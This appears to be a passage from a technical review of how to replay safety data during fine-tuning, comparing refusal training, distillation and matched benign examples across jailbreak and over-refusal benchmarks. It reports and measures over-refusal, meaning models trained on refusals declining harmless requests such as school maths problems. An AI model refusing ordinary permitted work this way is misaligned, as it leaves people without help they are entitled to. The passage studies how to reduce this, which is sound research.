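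The method in the last row needs no safety examples. It keeps the model's final hidden states on the task data close to those of the safety-trained model. Its refusal rates are low, but when the harmful share of the maths data rose from 10% to 20%, its attack success rate was 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for distillation on refusals. The paper also prints the same three attack success rates for this method with clean task data, which may be a copying error.

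With distillation, the number of replayed refusals made little difference. On maths, the attack success rate was 3.5% with 50 refusals, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250. Replay with supplied answers gave 5.8% at the default budget of 5% (250 examples). If both methods drew on similar refusals, changing the training target helped more than using five times as many examples.

### Changing the words of the refusal

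The supplied answer itself can also vary. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took 256 harmful requests from the pool by Bianchi and colleagues and had a language model rewrite the answers in several ways. Some answers contained a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", some explained why the request was harmful, and some did both. Kim and Kim mixed each version with the same 1,024 Alpaca examples and trained base models on the result. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful AdvBench requests and harmless XSTest requests:

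| Answer to harmful requests | Llama 3.1, AdvBench | Llama 3.1, XSTest | Mistral, AdvBench | Mistral, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 2% | 39% | 1% | 49% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 48% | 5% | 56% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 71% | 4% | 75% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4% | 80% | 6% | 83% |

Removing the stock refusal raised Llama's compliance with harmless requests from 39% to 71% and left its score on AdvBench unchanged. On a second set of blunt harmful requests, however, compliance rose from 2% to 6%. Explanations alone did slightly better than explanations with a stock refusal on four sets of harder harmful requests, for both models.

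Moving the refusal from the start of the answer to the end also raised Llama's compliance on XSTest from 39% to 60%. When every answer to a harmful request starts with the same few words, the model can learn to produce them whenever it sees a dangerous word. An answer that opens by explaining why counterfeiting is illegal is harder to produce without understanding the request.

These models had no earlier safety training, so the experiment shows how models learn to refuse rather than how they retain that behavior. Still, rewriting the refusals in a replay set as specific explanations takes little effort and leaves room for the same number of other examples.

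### Why ordinary benign examples help so little

According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training step on one harmful request makes the model more likely to refuse other requests, in proportion to how closely they are linked to it inside the model. Harmful requests are closely linked to one another, which is why safety training generalises. Harmless requests that look harmful are often closely linked to them too, so the model also becomes more likely to refuse those.

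The same reasoning suggests which benign examples should help. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one training step on a refusal raises the tendency to refuse by 1.0 for a similar harmful request and by 0.7 for a borderline harmless one. A step on a recipe from Alpaca might then lower both by 0.1, leaving them at +0.9 and +0.6. A step on a closely matched harmless request might instead lower the harmful one by 0.7 and the borderline one by 1.0, leaving them at +0.3 and −0.3. The matched example separates the two requests much better, but it also removes some of the protection against the harmful one.

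Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, built benign examples from harmful requests. They asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each request, then to rewrite the request with as few changes as possible so that nothing harmful remained. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open it and retrieve the documents legally. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the rewritten request, they tried again.

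The researchers call the harmless remainder a refusal trigger, because a model that learns to refuse the original request tends to refuse the remainder too. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which complies with most harmful requests, refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests at first. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When benign data had most of the weight in training, it still refused 71.4% of them and 45.4% of much looser rewrites.

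They then compared 248 matched benign examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, using the same refusals. The first four result columns are refusal rates on harmless requests, and the last is the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, all in per cent:

| Model and benign data | Koala | JailbreakBench, harmless | School maths | OR-Bench-hard | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 5.0 | 10 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
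| Llama 3, Alpaca | 57.2 | 96 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3, matched | 21.1 | 56 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 3.3 | 6 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 43.3 | 90 | 30.4 | 99.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, matched | 15.0 | 75 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 4.9 |

The matched examples led to far less over-refusal with about one ninetieth of the benign data, but attack success was a few points higher. In the table, refusal stayed well above its starting level everywhere except on school maths, although Xue and colleagues claim that it returned to that level.

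The Alpaca result is suspiciously bad, because a model that has just trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions shouldn't refuse almost every school maths problem. Bianchi and colleagues mixed 2,000 safety examples with 20,000 from Alpaca and found no noticeable loss of general ability. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the refusals may have had far more weight in training than they would in normal replay, which would mean the comparison exaggerates the advantage of matching. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, a crude method.

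A second comparison avoids the weak baseline. Replacing the matched examples with rewrites that each dropped one detail raised Llama's refusal rate on Koala, a set of ordinary questions, from 21.1% to 54.6%. Looser rewrites raised it to 60.3%. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% with the first set of rewrites and 4.2% with the looser ones. The direction of these changes fits the account above, though the first rise in refusals is surprisingly large for such a small change in wording.

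López-Ávila and colleagues found a similar benefit from matching in their work on political persuasion. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. For example, a request for manipulative election messages might be paired with a factual question about the election. Adding about 5,000 of these harmless counterparts to a training set with more than 32,000 refusals lowered over-refusal on new harmless counterparts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusal of the matching harmful requests also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

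Their method used supplied answers for the refusals and distillation for the benign examples. This division is sensible when the original model is too compliant, because the refusals teach it new behaviour while distillation preserves its existing behaviour on harmless requests.

### Borrowed answers and the model's own

Companies rarely publish the data from a model's original safety training, so developers usually use a public safety dataset. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) instead had each model produce its own safety data. They told the model that it had refused a request on some topic, such as theft or self-harm, and asked it to repeat that request. They also wrote the first words of its reply, which the model completed with a plausible request. They repeated this for 38 topics, filtered out duplicates and nonsense, and collected the model's answers to the remaining requests.

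They then fine-tuned four models on five tasks with 10% safety data. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on four sets of test requests, averaged over the tasks:

| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

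BeaverTails again made most models much less safe, even though Fang and colleagues had removed the answers labelled unsafe. Aegis helped three models and harmed one. The models' own data helped all four. On OLMo 2, the only one whose safety training data is public, that data worked about as well as the original data (0.60%).

But the model's own answers weren't the main reason. With the raw answers, Llama 3's rate was 5.91%, hardly better than the 6.28% with no safety data. Removing the unsafe answers after filtering the requests lowered it to 4.99%. It fell to 0.58% only when the researchers kept those requests, had the model write refusals to them, and made them up to half of the safety data. This agrees with the DataRx result on easy and hard refusals and suggests why distillation from a weak original model achieves so little.

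Fang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and their method could easily increase it. As an example of a request that needed a new refusal, they give one for a vivid murder scene in a crime novel. Llama 3 had agreed to help, which many people would consider the right answer. The researchers used the same classifier to pick out the unsafe answers and to grade the final models, so the models may partly have learned to match its classifications.

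The evidence that a model's own answers are better is more direct for benign examples. López-Ávila and colleagues took 5,000 harmless requests with answers from elsewhere and replaced those answers with the model's own, after checking that the new answers weren't refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, with a modest rise in unsafe answers. The check may explain part of the gain, since the original answers hadn't been checked for refusals.

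### How many benign examples to add

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran the most direct test of proportion in replay. They kept the set at 500 examples but changed it from 350 refusals and 150 benign examples to 250 of each. They tried this only on Mistral, with the combined signals and two task orders:

| Task order and replay set | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench-hard |
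|---|---|---|---|
| Science, summaries, code, 350 and 150 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| Science, summaries, code, 250 and 250 | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
| Summaries, code, science, 350 and 150 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| Summaries, code, science, 250 and 250 | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 to 15 points, while harmful answers rose by 1 to 6. On XSTest, over-refusal changed by only a few requests. Even with equal numbers of benign examples and refusals, the model refused far more of OR-Bench-hard than the original Mistral did. It isn't clear whether the extra benign examples or the smaller number of refusals caused these changes.

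*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* reports a cleaner comparison, because it adds benign examples without removing any refusals. It isn't replay, since there were no task data, but the models already had safety training. The refusals answered jailbreak-style prompts, and the benign examples had the same style. One version used the half of the prompts that the model most often answered harmfully ("hard"), and another used a random half. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

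| Training data | Harmful answers, jailbreak style | Refusals, harmless jailbreak style | Refusals, plain harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hard refusals | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random refusals | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hard refusals, equal number of benign | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random refusals, equal number of benign | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Adding an equal number of matched benign examples undid much of the over-refusal and kept most of the safety gain. With benign examples in the mixture, the hard refusals made the model safer than random ones did, but they also raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts in the same style by 19 points more. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same pattern. Compared with random refusals, the hard ones may therefore make the model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless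 ones. A developer could perhaps get a similar result from random refusals with fewer benign examples. Other rules that favour refusals the model doesn't already give could have the same side effect, so a selected set should have to beat a random one at the same level of over-refusal to count as better.

On this evidence, the benign examples in a replay set should match the harmful requests in topic, style and length but have a harmless purpose. General instructions from a collection like Alpaca add little, and the task data already supply ordinary requests. The answers should preferably come from the original model and be checked for helpfulness before use.

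Equal numbers of refusals and benign examples seem a reasonable starting point, but nobody has tested a range of proportions in replay. Benign examples that closely match the refused requests may need a smaller share, as in the political experiment, where they were outnumbered by more than six to one. A model that is already overcautious may need more benign examples, with supplied answers rather than distilled ones, because distillation would also preserve the overcaution.
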